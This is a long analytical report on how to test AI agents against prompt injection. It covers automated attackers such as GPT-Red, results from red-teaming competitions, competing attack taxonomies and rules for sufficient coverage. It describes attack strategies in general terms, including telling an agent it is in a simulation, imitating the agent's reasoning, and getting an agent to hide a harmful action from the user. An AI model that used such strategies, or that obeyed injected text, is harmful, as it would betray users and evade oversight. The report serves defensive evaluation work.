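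The competition also gives some reason to think that fixed tests are informative. Claude models had the lowest attack success rates, and a Claude model had also been among the best at resisting AgentDojo's known attacks. Scores on known attacks may therefore help show which of two agents is harder to break, even when they badly understate how often each would fail. However, this evidence comes from only one developer's models. By contrast, Nasr and colleagues observed that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break.

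*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of feedback from that of extra attempts by comparing two ways for an attacking model to use the same number of queries to a GPT-5-series model. The attacker either made independent attempts or read the target's response and revised the attack before trying again. Revising produced more successes, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. A k-attempt test that only repeats fixed attacks will therefore tend to underestimate how often a persistent attacker succeeds.

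OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes how the company also tried its automated attacker, GPT-Red, on a live AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and practised on a simulation of it. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, making the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. The attacker in the objection also practises in private and then attacks once. An outsider would first have to build a simulation close enough to the real agent.

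All of this evidence comes from researchers and contestants, so it shows what attackers can do but not how often criminals do it. Some criminals probably reuse published attacks without changing them. Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tested, but they accept that detectors are still useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. A pass against known attacks is directly relevant to these attackers, but it is a poor guide to how an agent will hold up against a skilled attacker with a valuable target.

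### People and automated attackers

In 2025, people were still stronger attackers than automated search. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants as a group succeeded every time.

By July 2026, however, OpenAI had recreated scenarios from a later Gray Swan competition, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people. OpenAI had not trained GPT-Red on these scenarios or goals.

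Access to the target explains part of GPT-Red's lead. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model not specially trained as an attacker. When GPT-5.5 wrote attacks without querying the target, it did about as well as people. It did much better when it could query the target, and GPT-Red, which had trained with such access, did better still. On ten separate data-theft tasks, GPT-5.5 matched GPT-Red on the easy ones but stopped making progress on the harder ones.

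The figures from 2025 and 2026 do not directly measure progress, because the earlier human score pools the efforts of many contestants and the targets were different. Wallace and colleagues also caution that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything, since people may think of new scenarios or classes of attack that it would not consider. Developers can now run a strong adaptive test on every new model without organising a competition each time.

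### Whether training on generated attacks helps against new ones

The best reply to the objection is that defenders can adapt too. If developers train a model on enough varied attacks, it may learn to ignore unauthorised instructions in general, and its resistance to known attacks would then carry over to unknown ones.

According to Nasr and colleagues, earlier work on image recognition showed that training classifiers on a fixed set of attacks gave protection that soon failed against adaptive attackers. Training made the classifiers meaningfully robust only when researchers kept re-optimising the attacks throughout training, and only against the kind of attack used.

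GPT-Red's training takes this approach. In each round, the software picks a task, a place where an outsider could insert text and a goal for the attacker. GPT-Red tries out draft attacks on a defending model and submits a final one. The defender then continues its task with that attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works and follows the rules of the threat model, while the defender earns one if it resists the attack and finishes the original task. Both models learn from the result.

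Wallace and colleagues compared this method with training against attackers that did not learn. Defenders that faced a learning attacker improved fastest on direct injection tests they had not trained on, and ended up the most robust. OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. The researchers kept some material out of that training to see how far the resistance would spread:

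- Stronger attacks: GPT-5.6 trained on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and faced the stronger half in the test.
- New tasks: the researchers held back one dataset from each broad area, such as web search, and the whole area of agentic coding.
- Fresh attacks: GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the recreated competition scenarios, with access to the model and the chance to revise.
- Human attacks: the researchers replayed the attacks that people had written for the 2025 competition.

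GPT-5.6's resistance rose above 50% on the stronger attacks and new tasks, with a high of 89%. GPT-Red's fresh attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time, and none of the replayed human attacks worked. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of one family of direct attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, while GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2%. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's ordinary capabilities did not suffer, so the gains do not seem to come from refusing more work.

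Some of these results support the reply better than others. The replayed human attacks are a fixed test, so they show that GPT-5.6 resists the human attacks of 2025, but people who could study GPT-5.6 might still find attacks that work. GPT-Red discovered the family of attacks that imitate reasoning, and GPT-5.6 could learn from that family in training. The new tasks are better evidence. GPT-5.6 still failed noticeably often on them, although the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult material and some grading errors made a perfect score impossible.

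GPT-Red failed more than 96% of the time against GPT-5.6, an impressive result for GPT-5.6 because GPT-Red could adapt during the exercise. But GPT-5.6 had learned from GPT-Red, while GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. When attacker and defender learned together, the attacker kept moving on to new approaches once the defender learned to stop the old ones. Later versions of the attacker also did better against nearly every version of the defender. GPT-Red would probably succeed more often if it were retrained against GPT-5.6.

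Gray Swan's human-written attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol on 3.1% of single attempts, which is close to GPT-Red's rate. This is a partial check, but it suggests that the model's resistance is not limited to GPT-Red's style of attack.

There is less evidence for late-2026 models, but it supports the same conclusion. In September OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaking models that could hold a long conversation, respond to Astra's answers and change strategy. OpenAI had not used these attackers in training and describes them as quite different from those it had. The test counted Astra as successful only if it resisted every attempt within the attacker's budget, and Astra did better than earlier models. This is the most direct sign that resistance can extend to unfamiliar adaptive attackers, although the test covered only jailbreaks, and OpenAI ran both the attackers and the model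 they attacked.

The claim that resistance does not carry over was therefore nearly right for the defences of 2025 but is too strong for the models of late 2026. Training on a large and changing supply of attacks produces some general resistance, though how general is uncertain, and Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved". GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, attacks that use images and attacks spread over several turns, so its low success rates are weaker evidence of resistance to those.

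### What low success rates cost the attacker

Even imperfect resistance can protect users by forcing attackers to make more attempts, which takes time and gives the defender more chances to notice. GPT-Red's indirect injections succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, as TechRepublic reported, and in 0.21% against Astra. If every scenario were equally difficult, an attacker would need about 27 attempts on average to succeed once against Sol and about 480 against Astra.

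However, successful attacks tend to cluster in a few weak scenarios, so these averages can mislead. Safeguards can increase the number of scenarios in which even a persistent attacker fails. VentureBeat reported that for Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface, safeguards reduced the breach rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, which is still more than half.

The resources needed to find an attack also matter, and the evidence on them is mixed. OpenAI used about as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it did for some of its largest post-training runs, and it keeps the model for internal use. Few criminals could build an equivalent. But Franco's attacking models were modest in size, at 27 and 32 billion parameters, and anyone can download them. They still produced hundreds of harmful answers from each Claude model, mostly within only one or two rounds.

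Nasr and colleagues hold AI defences to the standard of cryptography, where breaking a system would take more computation than anyone can perform. They argue that a defence that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours does not meet that standard. The standard is sensible for a bank, because one successful theft could repay the expense of the attack. But perhaps no attacker would pay for a day on a cluster to compromise an agent that can only draft replies to restaurant reviews. A low attack success rate therefore offers more protection where attackers have little to gain.

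### What an adaptive test has to specify

A standard can meet much of the objection by adding an adaptive test to its catalogue, but the result will depend on the attacker the testers choose. The standard would need to specify what the attacker knows about the defences, how many queries they may make and what they see in return. Knowledge of the defences raised the attack success rate against MELON by 19 percentage points. GPT-Red often had access to the target's full run and the probabilities the target assigned to its words, which a stranger emailing someone else's agent would not normally have.

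The attacker, like a catalogue, should be one the developer did not use in training. OpenAI's jailbreak test of Astra met this condition.

Nasr and colleagues recommend testing with people as well as automated methods, and telling those people about every defence in the system. They also warn developers against treating any one automated attack as a target to beat, because that would turn an adaptive test back into a known-attack test. Even a very thorough test can show only that a particular attacker, with a stated budget and level of access, failed to break the agent, so it cannot prove that the agent is robust.

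## How many attack families a test must cover

An attacker can word the same attack in endless ways, so testers sample from attack families and report how many they covered. That number depends on how they divide attacks into families, and the main published lists divide them differently.

### What puts two attacks in the same family

Attacks in the same family share a mechanism, but testers can define a mechanism broadly or narrowly. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues faced this choice in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, their March 2026 study of a Gray Swan competition. A language model labelled each submitted attack with up to eight strategies, producing more than 150,000 descriptions, which software sorted into nearly 1,000 clusters. The researchers then used a second model to shorten the list, checked the result by hand and ended up with 27 strategies, such as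 imitating the agent's own reasoning or promising it a reward.

A test with one attack for each strategy would cover 100% of the final list but could cover as little as 3% of the clusters. The average attack also used about four strategies. When such an attack succeeds, it is unclear which strategy was responsible. Testers who count it towards all four will report higher coverage than testers who assign it to one.

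Dziemian and colleagues also grouped successful attacks with nearly identical text and kept only the groups that worked in at least three scenarios. This left five groups containing 117 attacks. The same competition can therefore yield 5, 27 or nearly 1,000 families, although the five groups leave out most of the successful attacks.

Specialists also disagree about where one attack family ends and another begins. Cisco listed prompt injection and jailbreaks separately in the first version of its taxonomy. Its paper *Evolving With Agentic Risk* explains that the second version merges them because the distinction was hard to apply, and that five researchers would probably classify the hardest cases differently. Merging the families makes attacks easier to label but can hide large differences in how often they succeed. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect injections succeeded roughly 75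 times as often as direct ones, which overlap with jailbreaks.

Attack families are most useful for a pass mark when resistance to some attacks in the family predicts resistance to the rest, because testers can then rely on a sample. Indirect prompt injection is too broad a family for this. CAISI's new attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and AgentDojo's attacks were all indirect prompt injections, but the strongest of CAISI's worked far more often than AgentDojo's.

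### Dividing attacks by mechanism, entry point, goal and harm

Published lists mainly classify attacks by how they influence the model, where they enter, what the attacker wants or what damage they do. The table classifies the poisoned bill from AgentDojo's banking setting in all four ways, assuming that its hidden text is disguised as an official notice.

| Basis for the families | Family of the poisoned bill | Main problem for a coverage figure |
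|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Impersonating an authority | Attackers can invent new mechanisms |
| Entry point | A file that the agent opens | One file can carry any kind of attack |
| Attacker's goal | Making the agent act against the user's wishes | One technique can serve several goals |
| Harm caused | Loss of money | The possible harms differ between products |

NIST's taxonomy groups attacks first by the attacker's goal. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, indexes attacks on generative AI in 20 entries under five headings. Indirect prompt injection appears under three of them: disrupting a service, corrupting its results and stealing private information. The repetition is deliberate, because attackers can use the same technique for different goals.

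It also makes the coverage figure ambiguous, because auditors could run the same test for indirect prompt injection and report different figures. An auditor who counts every entry with that name can claim 3 of 20 entries, or 15%. One who counts repeated entries only once can claim 1 of 13 types of attack, or 8%. Vassilev and colleagues also describe two other entries, both about leaking private data, as ways of using indirect injection, so a generous auditor could claim 5 of 20, or 25%.

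The draft successor that NIST published in November 2026 has a separate index for attacks on agents. The index should make it easier to see which attacks are relevant to an agent. The draft still classifies attacks by stage of the system's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST is accepting comments until December 18, so the categories may still change.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue from a US non-profit organisation, groups attacks by the stages of an intrusion. Its tactics are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as gaining access or stealing data, and its techniques are ways of achieving them. Prompt injection is one technique with a few variants, so ATLAS is more useful for showing where an injection fits into a larger attack than for distinguishing one injection from another. *Enterprise Security in the Agentic AI Era*, an online wiki, reports that ATLAS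 grew from 66 techniques to 84 in the first quarter of 2026. If MITRE kept all the old techniques, a test that covered the whole catalogue in January covered 79% of it by April.

The best-known list for agents comes from OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance. OWASP (2025) drew on more than 100 contributors for its ten main risks:

- Agent goal hijack
- Tool misuse and exploitation
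- Identity and privilege abuse
- Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
- Unexpected code execution
- Memory and context poisoning
- Insecure communication between agents
- Cascading failures
- Exploitation of human trust in agents
- Rogue agents

This list mixes all four ways of dividing attacks. For example, memory poisoning is defined by where an attack enters and unexpected code execution by what it causes. A single attack can also involve several of the listed risks. The security company Straiker, in *OWASP Just Released Its First Top 10 for Agentic AI*, describes a goal hijack that leads to tool misuse and then to cascading failures, which people miss because they trust the agent too much. A tester who staged that incident could claim to have covered four of the ten risks.

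OWASP also maintains a more detailed taxonomy of 17 threat types, according to Fidelis Security, another security company. The same incident would probably give a different percentage under that taxonomy.

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) argues that ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and the OWASP lists each cover only part of the field. Cisco was presenting its own framework as a more complete alternative, but the differences between the lists support its claim. The lists were also written to help people understand and manage risks, and their publishers don't promise that any of them is complete enough to set the scope of a test. Vassilev and colleagues say the NIST taxonomy is not exhaustive, and OWASP expects its list of core risks for agents to need expanding.

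### What the March 2026 competition found

The competition provides some evidence on which attacks need separate tests. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The organisers prepared 41 scenarios, which they also call behaviours: 18 with agents that call tools, 15 with coding agents and 8 with agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface.

In each scenario, the contestant had to make the agent take one harmful action. In most scenarios, the contestant also had to make the agent hide the attack from the user in its final reply. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to check for urgent emails, and the contestant won if the agent marked an email about a contract deadline as read and left it out of the summary.

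Contestants succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are probably higher than a real attacker would achieve with the same number of attempts, because contestants could see the earlier conversation and knew which action to aim for, and the organisers had asked for external filters to be turned off. Developers have since replaced most of the models, so the patterns in the results matter more now than the rates.

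An agent can have a low average attack success rate and still have a wide range of weaknesses. Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but contestants broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results, which exclude four from a trial round. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The largest of the five groups of near-identical attacks contained 63 attacks, which told the agent it was in a simulation. With only small changes, this type of attack worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such attacks may exploit weaknesses that models share in how they follow instructions. But a single contestant wrote all 63, so the group's size partly reflects one person's persistence. Other types of attack might have worked as widely if someone had tried them in as many scenarios.

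After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. The table shows how well attacks that had broken one model worked on the rest.

| Model the attacks had broken | Success rate on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% on Opus 4.5, above 10% on every other model |
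| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks mostly transferred from more robust models to less robust ones. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack that overcomes thorough safety training exploits a more basic weakness, whereas simpler attacks are enough to break a vulnerable model. The evidence from Opus 4.5 is limited because it comes from only 44 attacks. The researchers also ran each attack only once per model, and attacks often failed when repeated against the model they had broken.

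### Which families need separate tests

The transfer results imply that the number of tests needed depends on the agent. For a fairly weak agent, a modest set of attacks that have broken a very robust model may reveal most of the serious problems. For the most robust agent on the market, attacks collected from weaker models reveal very little, so testers have to find new ones. A standard that required the same number of attack families for every agent would therefore be least demanding for the most robust agents.

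Gray Swan built its July benchmark from attacks that worked on several models, which makes comparisons fairer but can leave out a weakness peculiar to one model. The competition results give some reason to expect such weaknesses. Imitating the agent's reasoning was among the most successful strategies against OpenAI's models, Anthropic's models and open-weight models (those anyone can download). But the open-weight models were also susceptible to strategies that ranked lower overall.

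Attack results for one kind of agent are a poor predictor of results for another. Dziemian and colleagues listed the three most successful attack strategies for each of tool use, coding and computer use, and only one strategy appeared on more than one list. A test that tries each attack family in only one setting could therefore miss the setting where that family works best.

Testers may also learn less than they expect from dividing attacks by strategy. The most successful strategy worked in 4.3% of attempts, compared with 3.2% for all attempts. The most and least robust models differed far more, by a factor of 17. This comparison is rough because contestants chose their own strategies and targets, and a strategy with a low overall rate can still work very well on a particular model. Still, a tester with a limited budget may learn more by trying a few strategies in many scenarios than by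 trying all 27 in one.

### Five rules for sufficient coverage

A standard has to say when testers have covered enough. There are at least five plausible rules:

- Testers try every family on a published list.
- The agent stays under the limit in its worst family, not just on average.
- The agent resists families that its developer withheld from training.
- Testers find no new family after a set amount of effort.
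- Testers try to cause every harmful action the agent can take.

A rule that requires testing every listed family is the easiest to audit, but a tester can satisfy it with one weak attack per family. MetaSecAlign would have scored well on indirect prompt injection against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, although a search-based attack from the same broad family almost always broke it.

A limit on the attack success rate in the worst family prevents good results elsewhere from hiding a serious weakness, but only if the families are narrow enough. If 8 of 20 attacks in one family succeed, the rate is 40%. Merging that family with another whose 180 attacks all fail lowers the rate to 4%, which would pass a 5% limit. A developer could therefore get a failing agent to pass, without changing it, by choosing a taxonomy with broader families.

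Very narrow families contain too few attacks for a reliable result. The smallest of the competition's five groups had six attacks. If attempts are independent, an agent that falls for 30% of such attacks would have about a 12% chance of resisting all six (0.7 to the power of 6). An agent that falls for only 1% would have about a 6% chance of failing at least once, and a single failure would give it a measured failure rate of 17%.

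Withholding attack families from training addresses a different problem, that a developer may have trained the agent to recognise the test. But the withheld attacks also need to be strong. If testers had withheld only the attacks that broke Qwen3 VL 235B, they would have recorded a 0% attack success rate against Opus 4.5, even though contestants broke it in 13 scenarios with other attacks. Withholding a whole strategy is also difficult because the average attack combines four, and the model may have been trained on the other three or on a close variant of the withheld one.

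Testers who search until they find nothing new do not need an existing list, but they may stop too early, because a long quiet period can come before an important discovery. In the competition, successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 VL 235B and Meta's SecAlign-70B began to rise faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because contestants had found a better strategy and were reusing it. Testers who stopped at 4,000 attempts might have missed such a strategy.

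The result of a search also depends on who takes part. Four of the five groups of near-identical attacks each came from a single contestant, so without those four people, out of 464 contestants, the organisers might have missed all four groups. Statisticians can use the pattern of discoveries so far to estimate how many families remain undiscovered, but those estimates also depend on how well the searchers represent future attackers.

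Testing every harmful action is the most promising of the five rules because the number of tests depends on what an agent can do, not on how many ways an attack can be worded. An agent has a limited number of tools and permissions, and the company that deploys it can list them. Removing a tool shortens the list. If an agent cannot send money, for example, the company does not need to test whether an attacker can make it do so.

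The number of tests can be manageable too. A bank's agent with 10 harmful actions and 5 entry points has 50 combinations. Trying 27 strategies on each combination, with 15 attempts per strategy, would take 20,250 runs, less than three times the roughly 7,100 in Gray Swan's test of Fable 5.1. The estimate assumes testers already have suitable attacks, and writing them could be much more expensive than running them.

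Harmful actions are harder to list than tools. Marking an email as read is usually harmless, but in the competition's example it could make the user miss a contract deadline. An injection that only makes the agent recommend a particular hotel may not require any tool call. An agent with access to a command line can do almost anything the computer allows, so its list would have to group actions into broad types, which again raises the problem of deciding where one type ends and another begins.

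The rule can also fail if testers cover every action but only one entry point. For example, Gemini-3-Flash resisted most attacks placed in a tool's output but fell for most of the same attacks placed in a tool's description.

### Smart cards: grading attacks by their difficulty

Other industries already certify products against lists of attacks. Bank cards and passports contain security chips that laboratories test under Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of IT products. Chip makers, laboratories and certification bodies jointly maintain a list of methods for attacking these chips. The methods include measuring how much power a chip uses while it handles a secret key, and disturbing its calculations with a laser.

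When an attack works, the laboratory gives it points for the time, skill, equipment, inside knowledge and number of sample chips the attacker needed. At the highest level of resistance, a chip passes only if every successful attack scores at least 31 points. A chip can therefore pass even if a known attack works, as long as the attack is difficult enough.

This approach is useful for agents because it makes testers record how hard each successful attack was to carry out, which an attack success rate alone does not show, and because it lets specialists add new methods to the list without rewriting the whole standard.

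But even a well-maintained list does not ensure that testers find every weakness in a listed family. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack that recovers secret keys from widely used Infineon chips by measuring their electromagnetic emissions. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 of the most demanding Common Criteria evaluations, even though laboratories knew about this general type of attack throughout.

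The comparison with agents fails on the work needed to repeat an attack. Common Criteria scores this separately from the work of finding the attack. Repeating an attack on a chip can still take substantial work, because the attacker usually needs the victim's card and laboratory equipment. But an attacker who finds text that works on an agent can copy it and send it to thousands of people with almost no extra work. Most of those victims would then get little protection from the attack having been hard to find, even if it scored highly for that.

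The scores would also go out of date faster than a chip's, because a developer may replace an agent's model within weeks, while a chip's hardware stays the same after certification. Time and skill are unstable measures when attackers can automate the search. GPT-Red has already outdone human contestants in scenarios recreated from the competition, so a program may soon be able to do work that needed an expert a year earlier.

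### Fingerprints and faces: a separate error rate for each type of fake

ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard for testing fingerprint and face recognition, covers fakes such as gelatine fingers, printed photographs and silicone masks. It groups these fakes by how they were made and calls each group a species. Testers report separately, for each species, how often the system mistakes a fake for a real person.

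Testers summarise the results for attacks of similar difficulty by the highest error rate. If a face scanner accepts none of 100 printed photographs, 2 of 100 faces on a screen and 30 of 100 silicone masks, testers use 30% rather than the average of about 11%. They also report how often the system rejects genuine users, which corresponds to an agent refusing ordinary work. The standard specifies how to measure and report these errors but leaves the pass mark to buyers and certification schemes.

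Agent developers could fairly easily report a separate rate for each attack family, alongside the completion rate for ordinary tasks. This would give buyers a breakdown that Anthropic's and OpenAI's published scores mostly lack.

The idea of an attack species is much harder to apply to AI agents than to face scanners. A laboratory can tell whether a mask is made of silicone, and it can make more masks by the same recipe to see how often they work. A text attack has no such recipe, and a small change in wording may make a failed attack succeed or move it into a different family. A face scanner also makes only one kind of decision, to accept or reject a person. An agent chooses between many actions, so its error rate for one family can be low when it sends emails and high when it runs code.

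## The demand for zero failures

Under a zero-failure standard, it matters less how testers divide attacks into families, because an agent fails if any attack within the threat model succeeds. But a call for zero failures can mean at least three different things:

- A clean test: no attack succeeded in a particular test.
- Total immunity: no attack can make the agent fail in any way.
- Limited immunity: no attack can cause one serious failure that the standard names.

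### Two versions of an email agent

Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email an AI agent and try to make it reveal a secret. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and its prompt told it never to reveal credentials, run commands or change its own files because of something in an email. Nobody obtained the secret in 6,000 attempts, according to Simon Willison's *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*.

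The agent had no failures in the test, but this does not show that it is immune to every attack. Its rules were only text in a prompt, so the model could still have broken them. In Anthropic's tests on a graphical interface, persistent attacks on the same model usually succeeded.

An email agent could be built in two versions. The open version can write to any address and relies on rules in its prompt. The restricted version runs inside software that rejects any message to an address outside the user's contact list. Suppose no attack on the open version succeeds in testing, but one malicious email makes the restricted version leave an urgent message out of its summary. The standard names one serious failure: sending an email to someone outside the contact list.

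| Demand | Open version | Restricted version |
|---|---|---|
| Clean test | Met | Not met |
| Total immunity | Not met | Not met |
| Limited immunity | Not met | Met |

The restricted version did worse in tests, but it is the better choice for a user who is mainly worried about a stranger receiving their tax documents.

How useful limited immunity is depends on how the failure is defined. The restricted version could still send the tax documents to the wrong contact, or leak them by opening a web address that contains their text. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a separate safeguard in ChatGPT against leaks through web addresses. When the safeguard detects that information from a conversation would reach a third party, it asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer.

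### The argument for zero failures

Willison argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that "in application security 99% is a failing grade". He was referring to detectors trained on past injections. Such a detector may catch 99% of new examples, but an attacker will look for the other 1%. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison also gives a failing grade to products that claim to catch 95% of attacks.

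The argument has four premises, although its supporters often leave the last one unstated:

- Attackers repeat what works.
- Agents run at such a scale that even a low failure rate produces many failures.
- One success can be enough to cause serious harm.
- A complete fix is possible.

There is good evidence that attackers can repeat a successful attack. OpenAI describes an attack email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It looked like routine business correspondence and worked against ChatGPT in 50% of tests with one particular user request. If attempts are independent, two copies of such an email have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once, and five copies have a 97% chance. An agent that blocked 99% of other attacks would be no less vulnerable to this email.

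Attacks can also spread between products. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, says that when hackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually soon exploits the same weakness in another system.

Defenders can limit this repetition by responding quickly. When OpenAI's automated attacker finds a new class of attack, the company trains its agents to resist it. Attackers also leave traces while refining an attack, and David C suggests that developers watch for failed tool calls as an early sign.

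A high resistance score can still mean many failures in a product with millions of users. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol model resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. At those rates, a million attempts of each type would produce about 100 successful direct attacks and 28,700 successful indirect ones, though these numbers are not forecasts.

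Whether one successful attack is enough to cause serious harm depends on what the agent can do. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which the user asked a browser agent to write an out-of-office reply. A malicious email in the inbox made the agent send the user's resignation to the CEO instead. The user could probably explain that mistake, but could not undo a leak of tax documents. Cross gives the example of EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers use an injection to steal data without any action by the user. By contrast, an injection that makes an agent recommend the wrong hotel usually does little damage.

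Together, these three premises support zero tolerance for serious and irreversible failures. They do not justify the same rule for every failure.

In a June 2025 post, Willison defended the remaining premise, that a complete fix is possible. Programmers who use parameterised queries correctly are fully protected against SQL injection, and if they make a mistake, they can correct it and restore that protection. Willison therefore thinks it reasonable to want a fix that always works when developers apply it correctly. Engineers have eliminated a class of attack before, but the comparison may not carry over to language models, which do not keep commands and data apart.

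### The case against zero failures

Buyers accept ordinary software with undiscovered flaws, so demanding total immunity from agents would hold them to a stricter standard than most other programs. Even a complete fix does not end failures quickly. David C notes that SQL injection attacks date from the 1990s and peaked around 2010. They became rare on websites only after a decade of breaches led to better default settings and programming methods.

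However, flaws in conventional software are often harder to exploit than flaws in agents. Vassilev says that finding and using an unknown flaw in conventional software has often taken the resources of a nation state. Hijacking an agent may take only a well-written email. A buyer can therefore tolerate rare failures that are hard to cause without having to tolerate ones that are easy to cause.

An agent that refuses every request would also pass unless the standard sets a minimum score for ordinary work. Even with that minimum, strict limits make an agent less useful. The restricted email agent, for example, cannot email a new accountant until the user adds the accountant's address.

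The software could instead ask the user to approve each new address, but the protection would depend on the user's attention. Willison warns that people who face constant approval requests may start agreeing to everything. Even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing attack in 2025, when he was tired from jet lag.

Agents may also fail less often than the people they replace. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to mislead the worker, so it uses software that caps refunds and flags suspicious emails. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist such deception better than a person, but it gives no failure rates for either.

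The Decoder calls OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection with online scams misleading. One important difference is that copies of an agent share the same weaknesses, whereas a scam that fools one employee may fail on the next. An agent could therefore fail less often than a person on average and still allow a much larger loss from a single attack.

The refund example is a good argument for limited immunity. The employer accepts that a customer will sometimes deceive the worker, but the cap limits how much any one deception can cost.

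### OpenAI and the NCSC on a complete fix

In December 2025, OpenAI and David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubted that developers would ever eliminate prompt injection. Neither organisation appears to have changed its view since.

David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special access on their behalf. Engineers can fix this weakness in ordinary programs, but David C argues that they cannot remove it from a language model. At worst, a prompt injection is then equivalent to giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. David C advises developers to plan for that outcome and to distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

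The NCSC's interim guidance on agents, published in August 2026, recommends sandboxing (running the agent in an isolated environment), human oversight and tight access controls (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) adds that companies should first decide how much autonomy an agent needs, and should not rely on the safety features built into the model. This advice fits David C's view because it assumes that the model may fail.

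OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that its nature made deterministic security guarantees "challenging". The company was announcing an update to the agent in its Atlas browser after OpenAI's automated attacker found a new class of successful attacks. In March 2026 it put more emphasis on limiting the harm a successful attack can do, and recommended designing systems with that aim.

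By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had one-sixth as many failures as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct injections, according to The Hacker News (2026). But OpenAI said it would keep expanding its automated testing alongside human testing, and its researchers still described robustness as far from solved.

Others in the field share this view. At a conference in June 2026, OWASP's Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem", as Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*. These expert judgements are based on how models work and how often attacks succeed, and they do not prove that a complete fix is impossible. Two recent mathematical results bear on that question.

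### Vassilev's theorem on guardrails

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI. Gödel showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev applies this idea to guardrails, a term that here covers all the filters, policies and technical controls that enforce an organisation's rules for an AI system. The main version of the theorem makes three assumptions:

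- Attacks reach the system as prompts, which are strings of text of any length.
- The guardrails consist of a finite set of rules that a computer can apply.
- A checker confirms a statement only if the statement is true and has a proof that the checker can verify.

The proof follows a 1974 argument by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

1. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because an attacker can always make an unacceptable prompt longer by adding harmless text.
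2. Choose a number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many unacceptable prompts.
3. Now write a program that searches through every unacceptable prompt and every possible proof. It outputs the first prompt for which the checker confirms the statement.
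4. The search program needs a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ n bits to store n. If n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
5. If the search program ever output a prompt, a program shorter than n bits would have produced that prompt, and the confirmed statement would be false. The checker therefore never confirms the statement for any unacceptable prompt, although it is true for infinitely many.

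Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow from the proof alone. The statement that the checker cannot confirm is about the length of the programs that output a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful, and a guardrail can block a prompt without knowing anything about such programs. For example, a filter that refuses every prompt is finite, and no attack can get past it. The conclusion is more plausible for guardrails that must also let ordinary requests through, but the proof does not include that requirement.

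Vassilev's observations about language support the conclusion better. A question about how people break bank encryption could come from a historian, a cryptographer or a thief, and the text may not show which. People can also disguise a request in endless ways, so a finite set of rules will probably misjudge some prompts.

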